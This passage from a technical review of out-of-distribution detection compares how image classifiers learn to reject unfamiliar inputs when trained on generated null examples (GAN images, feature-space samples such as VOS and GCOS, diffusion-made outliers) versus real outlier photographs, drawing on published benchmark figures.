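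Counterfactual images did best on every dataset, but the gains were small on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the gain over ordinary training was 2.2 points, and results varied with the choice of classes, with a standard deviation of 3.8. That variation affects every method, so it does not rule out a consistent gain. The search for these images relies on the ordinary classifier to detect when an image no longer belongs to a known class, so it will tend to miss the most important images, which belong to no known class but get a confident label.

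### Keeping the discriminator

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) uses the discriminator itself as the detector. The discriminator estimates whether an image is real, so a low score can be used to reject the image. Earlier attempts had worked poorly, and Kong and Ramanan found that the result depends heavily on when training stops. Longer training did not reliably help, and how well a discriminator spotted generated images did not predict how well it spotted real outliers. They therefore saved the discriminator at many points during training and kept the version that best separated known images from a set of real outliers.

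They tried discriminators that take pixels as input and others that take the known-class classifier's internal features, with a generator that produces such features. On held-back classes, the pixel version reached an AUROC of 97.1% for CIFAR-10 and 79.5% for TinyImageNet, and the feature version reached 97.3% and 90.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Neal and colleagues, because the outliers used to choose the discriminator came from the same classes as the test outliers.

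A second experiment avoids this problem. It used all 200 TinyImageNet classes as the known classes and took outliers from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The table shows the average AUROC over the 12 pairings in which the outliers available during development came from a different dataset than the test outliers.

| Detector | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real outliers only | 51.2 | 89.3 |
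| GAN, real outliers used only to choose the discriminator | 94.4 | 98.0 |
| GAN, also trained on real outliers | 95.9 | 98.0 |

This is good evidence that generated examples can help a detector reject kinds of image that its real outliers do not represent. However, a pixel discriminator chosen with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers had an AUROC of only 55% on MNIST digits, and Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased set of outliers could badly damage performance.

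They also tested the method on individual pixels of street scenes, where the unknown objects included strollers and street stalls. Without training on real outliers, the feature discriminator had an AUROC of 70.9%, slightly below the 72.1% of an ordinary softmax threshold. Training on real outliers alone gave 86.1%, and adding generated features raised this to 88.5%.

### Too real or too easy to spot

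A perfect generator would produce members of the known classes, while a poor one produces artefacts that a network can reject without learning anything about the classes. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) analysed a similar conflict in classifiers trained on a few labelled images, many unlabelled ones and a reject class of generated ones. They proved that a perfect generator does not guarantee better predictions than training on the labelled images alone. A useful generator instead produces images that fill the gaps between the classes without belonging to any of them.

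They also described two ways a real generator can fall short. It can put too many images inside a class, so that the classifier rejects real members, or it can collapse to a few kinds of image and leave gaps uncovered. Dai and colleagues saw many generated points land inside the data in a two-dimensional example, and saw collapse in their image experiments.

For null examples too, incomplete coverage has the most direct support, which comes from Vernekar and colleagues' clusters and the collapsed ImageNet mixtures. No experiment here shows a perfect generator, and Kong and Ramanan say GAN training hardly ever produces one in practice.

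However, a generator can produce images that show known classes, and a null label is then wrong about their content. Kong and Ramanan's pixel generator produced recognisable digits from the known classes, yet the discriminator easily identified them as fake. Lee and colleagues' generator also produced some digit-like images. A network can still fit the null label on such images by detecting artefacts. Making the images more realistic would not correct the label, because a realistic image of a known digit still belongs to a known class.

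Recent papers mostly treat these GAN methods as a starting point with known weaknesses. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) objects that G-OpenMax and counterfactual images require complex training and may not represent real unknown classes. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) describes generated unknowns as often poor in quality and less effective on complex datasets. The underlying ideas are still in use, however. *DisCoPatch* (2025) again uses an adversarially trained discriminator as the detector, and *BOOD* (2025) generates images to target the edge of the known classes, using diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step.

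## Do feature-space samples and diffusion images work better?

The last hidden layer of a classifier reduces each image to a short list of features, often only 128 numbers for small photographs. Sampling points in that space is much easier than generating images, and diffusion models have made it practical to turn such points back into pictures. Training with either the sampled points or the generated pictures can work better than training without null examples. The benefit varies widely with the loss, the test images and the network that training starts from, and some reruns found that these examples made results worse.

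### Sampling the tail of each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which makes new null examples throughout training:

1. Store the features of 1,000 recent training examples from each class.
2. Compute the mean of each class and one covariance matrix that all the classes share. Together these define a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, for each class.
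3. Draw 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely one.
4. Pass the kept points through the network's last layer to get their logits, and train the network to separate them from real features.

The training signal is a quantity called energy, which needs no extra class:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{l_k(x)}$$

Energy separates logits of 11, 7 and 7 from logits of 1, −3 and −3, which softmax scores alike: the energies are −11.0 and −1.0. A small network $\phi$ adjusts the energy, and the added loss is

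$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{v\,\sim\,\text{null}}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big]$$

This loss falls as $\phi(E)$ becomes negative for real inputs and positive for null ones.

If the features of a class were Gaussian, the density-ratio formula would give the ideal boundary. The kept points come from roughly the least likely 1 in 10,000 of the distribution. Outside the contour that encloses the other 99.99%, the null density $q$ is therefore about 10,000 times the real density $p$, and inside it $q$ is zero. The ideal classifier therefore rejects exactly the points outside the contour.

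The null examples form a thin layer. With 128 features, a typical member of a Gaussian class is about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples is about 14 away. Almost no null examples lie farther out, so the network has to extrapolate there.

Du and colleagues compared VOS with the energy score of a network trained without null examples. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and six OOD image sets, VOS lowered the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9% in one type of network and from 27.4% to 22.5% in another. VOS barely changed the first network's accuracy, which was 94.7% with VOS and 94.8% without it.

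Changing the score helped more than adding the null examples. The ordinary network had an FPR95 of 51.1% when the highest softmax probability was used as the score. Switching to energy lowered this by 18 percentage points, and VOS lowered it by another 8.

VOS also lowered FPR95 for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a scene and classify each one. The rate fell from 56.9% to 47.5% when the known classes were the 20 object classes of the PASCAL photograph collection and the OOD inputs were objects from COCO, another collection. For a detector trained on driving scenes, it fell from 60.1% to 44.3%.

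### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

VOS's Gaussian can be a poor fit for a class. Suppose the class's members form two equal clumps along a single feature, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the least likely of 10,000 samples is about 20 from the centre, while real members rarely lie more than 9 from it. VOS would place its null examples much too far out, and none in the empty gap between the clumps.

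Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, call the Gaussian assumption strong and restrictive. Their method, NPOS, assumes no particular shape and generates outliers by a form of rejection sampling, proposing points and discarding those that fail a test. According to Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, NPOS treats sparse neighbourhoods, where the nearest real examples are far away, as the sign of an outlier. Such a rule could find the gap between the two clumps.

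Sun and Liu report that NPOS did better than VOS on average, with an FPR95 of 44.0% compared with 49.0%, when the known classes were ImageNet-100 (100 classes of ImageNet photographs). The whole improvement came from one OOD set, pictures of textures, on which FPR95 fell from 66.1% to 9.0%. On the other three sets, which show plants, animals and scenes, NPOS was 11 to 14 points worse.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses the shape of each class more directly. Its method, GCOS, sets aside the main directions in feature space that account for 90% of a class's variance, leaving those along which the class varies least. It creates an outlier by moving from the class mean along one of these minor directions. The outlier's Mahalanobis distance from the class (its distance in standard deviations) must fall between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the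 distances for held-out real examples.

GCOS outliers differ from those of VOS even if the class is perfectly Gaussian. With 128 features, the 95% and 99% limits are at distances of about 12.5 and 13.0. A real example reaches such a distance through small deviations in all 128 directions. A GCOS outlier that follows a single minor direction is more than 12 standard deviations from the class mean in that direction and exactly at the mean in all others. It breaks a pattern that holds for nearly all members of the class, though such an extreme deviation may be easy for the network to recognise.

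Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS mainly on near OOD images. These were digits in the wrong colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective versions of familiar industrial parts, and retinal scans showing diseases not in the training data. They also trained networks with the earlier methods VOS, Dream-OOD and NCIS. Dream-OOD generates outlier images with a diffusion model, and NCIS extends it with a more flexible model of each class's shape. The table gives AUROC, using the energy score for the network trained without null examples.

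| Training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Industrial parts | Retinal scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No null examples | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 84.6 |
| VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 70.5 | 86.2 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 73.4 | 85.8 |
| NCIS | 96.7 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 92.0 |
| GCOS, main result | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 93.5 |
| GCOS, average of five runs | 92.9 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 76.6 | 91.4 |

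GCOS and NCIS both improved on ordinary training in all four tests, and GCOS still did when averaged over five runs. But on coloured digits, GCOS's five-run average is 6.6 points below its main result and also below VOS. Its FPR95 on that test was 1.0% in the main result but averaged 23.5% over the five runs, so the main result looks like a lucky run. Across the four tests, GCOS's five-run average is slightly below NCIS.

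VOS and Dream-OOD each made results much worse in one test, with VOS losing more than 14 points on industrial parts and Dream-OOD losing more than 9 on dog breeds. A shortage of training images doesn't seem to explain VOS's failure on parts, because VOS did very well on dogs and both collections have about 1,400 training images.

GCOS is fast when there are few classes. On one workstation graphics card, generating the outliers for a training batch took 36 milliseconds with 10 classes, 380 milliseconds with 100 and 3.8 seconds with 1,000.

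### From features back to pictures

A diffusion model is trained on images with varying amounts of added noise. Its network estimates the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more likely. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score through many small steps. A conditional model also receives a class label or a text description, which steers the result.

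Wahd (2024), in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, makes outliers by giving a diffusion model two labels at once. If an airplane has the code [1, 0] and a car has the code [0, 1], the code [1, 1] produces vehicles with features of both. The model never saw this code in training, and Wahd counts every image generated from it as an outlier. Ge and colleagues' earlier GAN produced unrealistic or collapsed images when they mixed ImageNet classes, whereas Wahd's CIFAR-10 hybrids are varied and have recognisable parts.

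The gain was small for an ordinary softmax classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its average AUROC over seven sets of OOD photographs rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. On CIFAR-100, the average rose even less, from 91.3% to 91.9%. The increase on Gaussian noise was much larger, from 83.7% to 97.6%.

Wahd also tried five losses based on the angles between features. Scaled cosine gained 6.5 points on CIFAR-100, the most of any loss. Accuracy on the known classes also rose with scaled cosine, from 92.3% to 96.8%, but fell by about half a point with the other losses. The cosine network without generated images was probably badly trained, so part of the gain may have little to do with outliers.

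Dream-OOD (2023) combines the VOS idea with a text-to-image model. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) places it directly after VOS among methods for making classifiers aware of unknowns. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that the features of each photograph match the text embedding of its class name, which is the list of numbers that represents the name inside the text-to-image model. It then samples unlikely points around each class and gives them to the diffusion model in place of the name. The resulting images are outliers because their embeddings have low likelihood, and a person can inspect them, unlike bare feature vectors.

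BOOD (2025) generates outliers using the classifier's decision boundaries instead of a likelihood. It alters a real image's features until they cross a boundary, then decodes them into a picture. An ordinary classifier assigns every point in feature space to a known class, so crossing a boundary always leads into another known class. BOOD's outliers therefore probably lie between classes, as blended images do, and cover the outer edges of the known classes less well.

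Sun and Liu object that a sparsely populated point is not always a useful one. It may lie near an informative class boundary, but it may also be drifting into another class or be impossible to decode into a meaningful picture. Their method, Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation (SBOG), therefore applies two tests. The first measures how poorly the real features $z_1, \dots, z_n$ support a candidate $v$:

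$$E_\varepsilon(v) = -\varepsilon \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(v,z_i)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly support fades with it. SBOG starts from the real examples with the least support and adds small random changes to produce candidates. Each candidate must pass two tests. Its support must be weaker than that of 95% of the real examples in the class, and it must stay close enough to the text embedding of the class name. SBOG then decodes the least supported candidate that passes both.

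With the second test, 82% of the candidates had a member of the intended class as their nearest real neighbour, compared with 38% without it. The test also makes it more likely that the picture simply shows the known class.

Sun and Liu derive the support measure from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, and distinguish it from ordinary density estimation. In their experiments the distinction seems to disappear. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure distance by cosine, and for vectors of length 1

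$$1 - u\cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u-v\|^2$$

The formula then ranks points exactly as a standard Gaussian kernel density estimate would, given the same width and reference points. Sun and Liu found that density estimation selected worse starting points than SBOG, but this is more likely due to different settings than to a different principle.

They report these average FPR95 values for detectors trained with each method:

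| Method | CIFAR-100 as known classes | ImageNet-100 as known classes |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 74.0 | 49.0 |
| NPOS | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| BOOD | 10.7 | 35.4 |
| SBOG | 12.4 | 15.3 |

The methods that decode outliers into pictures did better than the two that stay in feature space. Sun and Liu took the BOOD figures from earlier publications because BOOD has no public code. BOOD's large advantage over Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100 almost disappears on ImageNet-100. The comparison includes no network trained without null examples, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them helps.

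Decoding outliers into images takes a lot of compute. Sun and Liu generate 10,000 outliers per class and decode each one into an image, which comes to a million images for 100 classes.

They also tested where the outliers fall, using simulated time series whose true boundary is known. About 63% of SBOG's outliers fell in the target band just outside the boundary, compared with 31% for density estimation. Coverage of the most neglected part of the boundary was only about 1%. The newer methods still leave gaps along the edge of the data, as GANs did.

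### Choosing outliers by likelihood alone

Mukherjee, Milne and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, define outliers as a group. The group's log-likelihoods must be lower than those of ordinary images at every rank, and lower on average by at least a chosen amount $\rho$. Within each level of likelihood, the mix of images is the same as among ordinary images.

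This definition leads to a simple change in the diffusion model. If $p_t$ is the density of ordinary images at noise level $t$ and $q_t$ is the density of the outliers, then

$$\nabla \log q_t(x) = \big(1 + c_t\big)\,\nabla \log p_t(x)$$

where $c_t$ can depend on the likelihood of $x$. The new score is the old one multiplied by a number, so the model needs no retraining. Mukherjee and colleagues approximate $c_t$ by a constant that fades as the noise increases. For CIFAR-10 images and a $\rho$ of 250, their formula gives a value of −0.14 at the end of generation. The pull towards likely images is then 14% weaker than usual.

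The method lowered likelihoods by more than the target amounts. Targets of 50, 150 and 250 produced average drops of 71, 179 and 342. At moderate settings, the pictures still looked like ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Mukherjee and colleagues intended these outliers for stress-testing and did not train a classifier on them. If used as null examples, the outliers would still belong to the original classes, as an unlikely picture of a truck does, because the method only reweights images that the original distribution could already produce. VOS has the same problem in principle, because a perfectly fitted Gaussian would generate the rare members of each class. It reduces the problem by keeping only the most extreme 1 in 10,000 samples.

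### Better examples or a better loss?

Du and colleagues replaced the VOS samples with other null examples in the PASCAL detector. They say the versions differed only in how they made the outliers. But they also mention pushing the class scores for GAN images and blends towards equality, so the results for those two may reflect a slightly different loss.

| Null examples | AUROC on COCO objects |
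|---|---|
| None (energy score alone) | 83.7 |
| VOS samples | 88.7 |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0 |
| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Boxes that contain no known object | 63.5 to 77.3 |
| Noise added to real features | 66.7 to 68.0 |
| Blends of known objects | 61.2 to 64.0 |

The added loss does not help by itself, since most of these null examples made detection much worse than using none. Du and colleagues think the boxes failed because they are too similar to the known objects. But careful placement accounts for only part of VOS's gain, since plain noise generated without regard to the classes gave almost half as much improvement.

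The loss matters at least as much as the examples. When Du and colleagues kept the VOS samples but replaced the energy loss with a reject class, FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3%, which is worse than the 56.9% of the detector trained without null examples. On driving scenes, the reject class did help, with an FPR95 of 53.0% compared with 60.1% for no null examples, but the energy loss was better there too. By contrast, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a reject class and a uniform target do about equally well with real photographs as null examples.

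Karzanov and Detyniecki's experiments also separate the two. They combined GCOS outliers with the VOS loss, which can be compared with VOS itself (a change of outliers only) and with the full GCOS method (a change of loss only):

| Outliers | Loss | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 70.5 |
| GCOS | VOS | 93.2 | 99.4 | 80.1 |
| GCOS | GCOS | 99.5 | 99.6 | 79.2 |

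On retinal scans, the whole gain came from the better outliers. On coloured digits, the whole gain came with the new loss, though the average over five runs makes that gain doubtful. On dog breeds, there was almost no room for improvement.

GCOS outliers did no better than Gaussian outliers on the standard photograph sets. With the VOS loss and CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Gaussian outliers gave an average AUROC of 90.8% and GCOS outliers gave 88.3%. With CIFAR-100, both gave about 80.8%, and adding the GCOS loss lowered this to 78.5%.

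The cleanest test of the outlier rule comes from outside image classification. Sun and Liu took CARLA, an existing system for finding anomalies in time series such as sensor readings, and changed only its null examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over five datasets, F1 was 0.34 with random null examples, 0.36 with CARLA's own, 0.39 with nearest-neighbour or density rules, and 0.43 with SBOG. The choice of null examples clearly matters in this setting, though even the best score is low.

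### Different results for the same method

Published results for VOS differ by more than most of the gains reported for its successors. Two papers, one by Karzanov and Detyniecki and one by Sun and Liu, report results for VOS with ImageNet-100 as the known classes, the same type of network and OOD images from the same four collections. The average FPR95 is 28.4% in the first paper and 49.0% in the second, and on textures it is 16.5% and 66.1%.

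The likely reason is that Karzanov and Detyniecki started with a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs. That network had learned to tell the 100 known classes from 900 others, which is a kind of exposure to real outliers. From this starting point, VOS has a lower FPR95 than Sun and Liu report for NPOS, Dream-OOD and BOOD. GCOS, trained from the same starting point, had an FPR95 of 27.6%, barely better than VOS.

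VOS sometimes does worse than the energy score alone. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Karzanov and Detyniecki list an FPR95 of 84.5% for VOS and 79.6% for energy alone on textures, and 84.0% and 80.2% on scenes. GCOS also did worse than energy alone in object detection, with PASCAL objects as the known classes and OpenImages objects as OOD inputs. Its FPR95 was 60.7%, compared with 58.7% for energy alone.

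Even the baseline without null examples can be uncertain. For dog breeds, Karzanov and Detyniecki report an AUROC of 88.4% when the score is energy and 58.4% when it is the highest logit. With ten classes, energy is always within $\log 10$, or about 2.3, of the negative of the highest logit. Scores that close would rarely differ by 30 points in AUROC on the same network, so the figures probably come from networks trained in different ways. GCOS gained 11 points on dogs over the higher baseline and 41 over the lower one.

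## How do generated null examples compare with real outliers?

Photographs of unrelated things are easy to download and can serve as null examples without a generator. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Outlier Exposure, which trains on such photographs, and it did far better than GAN images in their tests. Real outliers also do better in later benchmarks, but by a smaller margin that depends heavily on how closely the training outliers resemble the test images.

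### Outlier Exposure on images

Outlier Exposure usually takes a trained classifier and continues training it on the known classes, while applying the uniform target to the outliers with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5. For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Ten more passes over the known data were enough, and this training often used only about 1% of the outlier collection.

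They tuned $\lambda$ on noise and on altered training images, such as averages of two photographs and photographs cut into 16 shuffled patches. They did not use the test sets to choose it.

Their FPR95 treats outliers as the positive class, the reverse of the usual convention, so it is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. The table gives averages over eight or nine OOD test sets. The classifiers for Tiny ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs, used a larger version of ImageNet as outliers.

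| Known classes | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

Three of the test sets in each average are noise or computer-drawn blobs. After Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected all three easily. If they are left out of the average, its FPR95 still falls from 40.3% to 14.9%, so most of the improvement remains. But for the Tiny ImageNet classifier, the two kinds of noise were the hardest tests after Outlier Exposure, with false alarm rates of 45% and 49%.

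The training outliers did not have to resemble the test images. Training the house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers cut its false-alarm rate on a test with icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%.

### The comparison with GAN images

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran Lee and colleagues' code, which trains a classifier together with a GAN that is trained to generate examples near the edge of the known classes. They then fine-tuned the resulting classifier on real outliers.

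| Known classes | Measure | Ordinary training | GAN images | GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The GAN images slightly improved AUROC on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 they raised the number of false alarms at the strict threshold.

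The comparison used one network of each kind, all with the same architecture, and tested each on the same sets. But the network in the last column was trained on both kinds of null example, and for longer. No network in this comparison was trained on real outliers alone, but the CIFAR-10 network in the main experiment was. It reached 9.5% with a narrower architecture, so the GAN stage probably contributed little to the 11.8%.

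The GAN also ran with default settings. Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs on images from each OOD test set. Doing the same here would have been unfair, but Hendrycks and colleagues did use their artificial outliers to tune $\lambda$ for the real ones. The result is therefore good evidence against an untuned 2017 GAN, but weaker evidence against generated images in general.

Diffusion images have done better. Du compared 100,000 images generated by Dream-OOD with 300,000 random web images on CIFAR-100, using the same training configuration. Dream-OOD had a better FPR95, at 40.3% against 54.3% for the real images, but a slightly worse AUROC, at 90.2% against 91.3%.

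Real outliers can also be a poor choice, as house numbers were for Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tried both house numbers and CIFAR-10 as outliers for CIFAR-100 classifiers, alongside generated images designed to be close to the known classes. It concludes that the generated images are useful for training as well as testing.

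### How many outliers, and how varied?

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes that served as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are outliers, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would score about 17% because the tests contain one outlier for every five known images.

| Outliers in training | Average precision |
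|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 59.2% |
| 10 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 classes | 85.3% |
| Web photographs (main experiment) | 90.5% |

Ten classes brought most of the improvement, and classes beyond the first 30 added almost nothing. Each extra class can bring 500 more images, so the test may mix the effects of variety and quantity. Two other results separate these effects better because they use the same number of images. Cutting the web photographs to 50,000 barely changed detection, but CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in only ten classes, was nearly useless as a source of outliers for CIFAR-100.

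Far fewer examples can be enough for an easier task. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied anomaly detection with a single normal class, such as airplanes, where every other class in the dataset is an anomaly at test time. The detector only has to separate normal images from everything else, not tell several known classes apart.

Ordinary two-class networks, each trained to separate one class, such as airplanes, from random photographs, had an average AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes. The best earlier method without outliers had 94.3% and 91.6%. On ImageNet, about 256 random outliers were enough to beat that method.

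Liznerski and colleagues then used only a single outlier image to train a network that pulls normal images towards one point in feature space and pushes the outlier away. With the best outlier they could find for each class, the network's AUROC was 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. With the worst outlier, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 43.3%, below chance.

The search for the best image used the test results, so the 79.3% shows how much a single image can help, but a designer could not count on finding that image in advance. For this network, training with the best image worked roughly as well as training with 32 random ones. The detector still performed well below the best methods that use no outliers.

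In these tests, the variety of outliers mattered less than it did for Hendrycks and colleagues. A network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was already a competitive automobile detector, even though the test contained no beavers. More outlier classes still improved the results. Variety probably mattered less because a single class occupies a fairly compact region, and almost any outlier is enough for the network to learn which features set the class apart. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, treating all classes but one as normal, the detectors needed more outliers. Rejecting outliers with a classifier that has ten or a hundred known classes is closer to this reversed task.

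They also tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, by checking whether an image matched "a photo of a" followed by the class name better than "a photo of something". With no further training, CLIP reached an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes, better than networks trained from scratch with outliers. On MNIST its AUROC was only 59.0%. For common objects, null examples may add little to a large pretrained model, though its training data may include the kinds of object that the test counts as unfamiliar.

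### Learning the dataset instead of the content

Hendrycks and colleagues removed CIFAR images from their web outliers, so no CIFAR test image appeared in training, but the two sources can still show the same kinds of object. In the first version of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *OpenOOD v1.5* that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification without anyone noticing.

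Even when the outliers and the in-distribution data share no classes, a network may learn to recognise which dataset an image comes from. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors trained on outliers from another dataset tend to overfit to style differences between the datasets.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured a version of this effect. They fitted detectors to the features of finished classifiers, using real OOD images. In one test, half of each OOD dataset was available for fitting and the other half served as the test. In the other, the detector saw only different OOD datasets before the test. For a linear detector, the AUROCs were:

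| Known classes | No fitting | Fitted on the same OOD dataset | Fitted on other OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1 | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

When the test outliers came from a new source, only about a quarter of the apparent gain from fitting on real outliers remained on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 the fitting made detection worse. These detectors leave the classifier unchanged, so the figures do not apply directly to Outlier Exposure, which retrains it. But they do show how misleading a test can be when its outliers come from the same source as the training outliers.

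*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its OOD datasets into two groups and takes training outliers only from the group not used for testing.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, the original source of outliers, withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge the offensive labels and say they used the collection to keep their results comparable with earlier work. For the CIFAR datasets, *OpenOOD v1.5* instead takes its outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the known classes nor the test classes. For ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, it uses the remaining 800. *AOE* (2026) still uses both sets.

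### Near images and larger datasets

Outlier Exposure helped least where Hendrycks and colleagues' unfamiliar test images were closest to the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it cut the false-alarm rate from 28.8% to 4.8% on house numbers, but only from 43.5% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unfamiliar, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the scene classifier tested on 69 new kinds of scene, the rate rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.5%.

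In a small experiment, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a reject class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

*OpenOOD v1.5* ranks methods that train without null examples, with synthetic ones and with real ones under the same protocol. The table shows its AUROCs for near and far OOD images, averaged over three training runs. VOS, which samples null examples in feature space, is best compared with the energy score, because VOS trains the same quantity.

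| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No null examples, softmax score | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| No null examples, energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| VOS | 87.7 | 90.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

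VOS barely improved on the energy score, except for a 1.5-point gain on far images with CIFAR-100. OpenGAN, which did very well in its designers' tests, scored 54% on near images and 55% on far ones with CIFAR-10, little better than chance. NPOS, another feature-space method, beat Outlier Exposure on far images with ImageNet-200 (94.5%), but so did several methods that use no null examples.

Outlier Exposure led clearly on near images with both CIFAR datasets, but this may not contradict the earlier weakness. One of the two near test sets is Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers come from other ImageNet classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* attributes the CIFAR-100 result to this similarity. The other near set for CIFAR-100 is CIFAR-10. If the network detected Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly, the average of 88.3% would imply about 77% for CIFAR-10, close to the 75.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

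On ImageNet-200, the advantage on near images shrank to 1.5 points, and on far images Outlier Exposure did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Newer results continue this pattern at full ImageNet scale. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report these FPR95 values, here in the usual sense of outliers wrongly accepted:

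| Method | Real outliers in training? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | No | 52.2 | 75.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 13.8 | 61.9 |
| RecOE | Yes | 4.4 | 36.3 |

Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, did worse than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 but better on ImageNet. RecOE, Shen and colleagues' method, learns two small sets of feature directions, one that describes known images well and one that describes outliers well, then checks which set fits a new image better.

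RecOE's lead on ImageNet is hard to attribute to the outliers alone, because RecOE also retrained the whole network, which raised accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7%. Mahalanobis++ used the less accurate original network. When Shen and colleagues froze that original network and learned only the two sets of directions, FPR95 was 46.8% and AUROC was 88.2%. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 88.1% on the same network without using any outliers.

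The choice of outliers also mattered. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers, RecOE still had a lower FPR95 than plain Outlier Exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was worse (80.8% against 85.8%).

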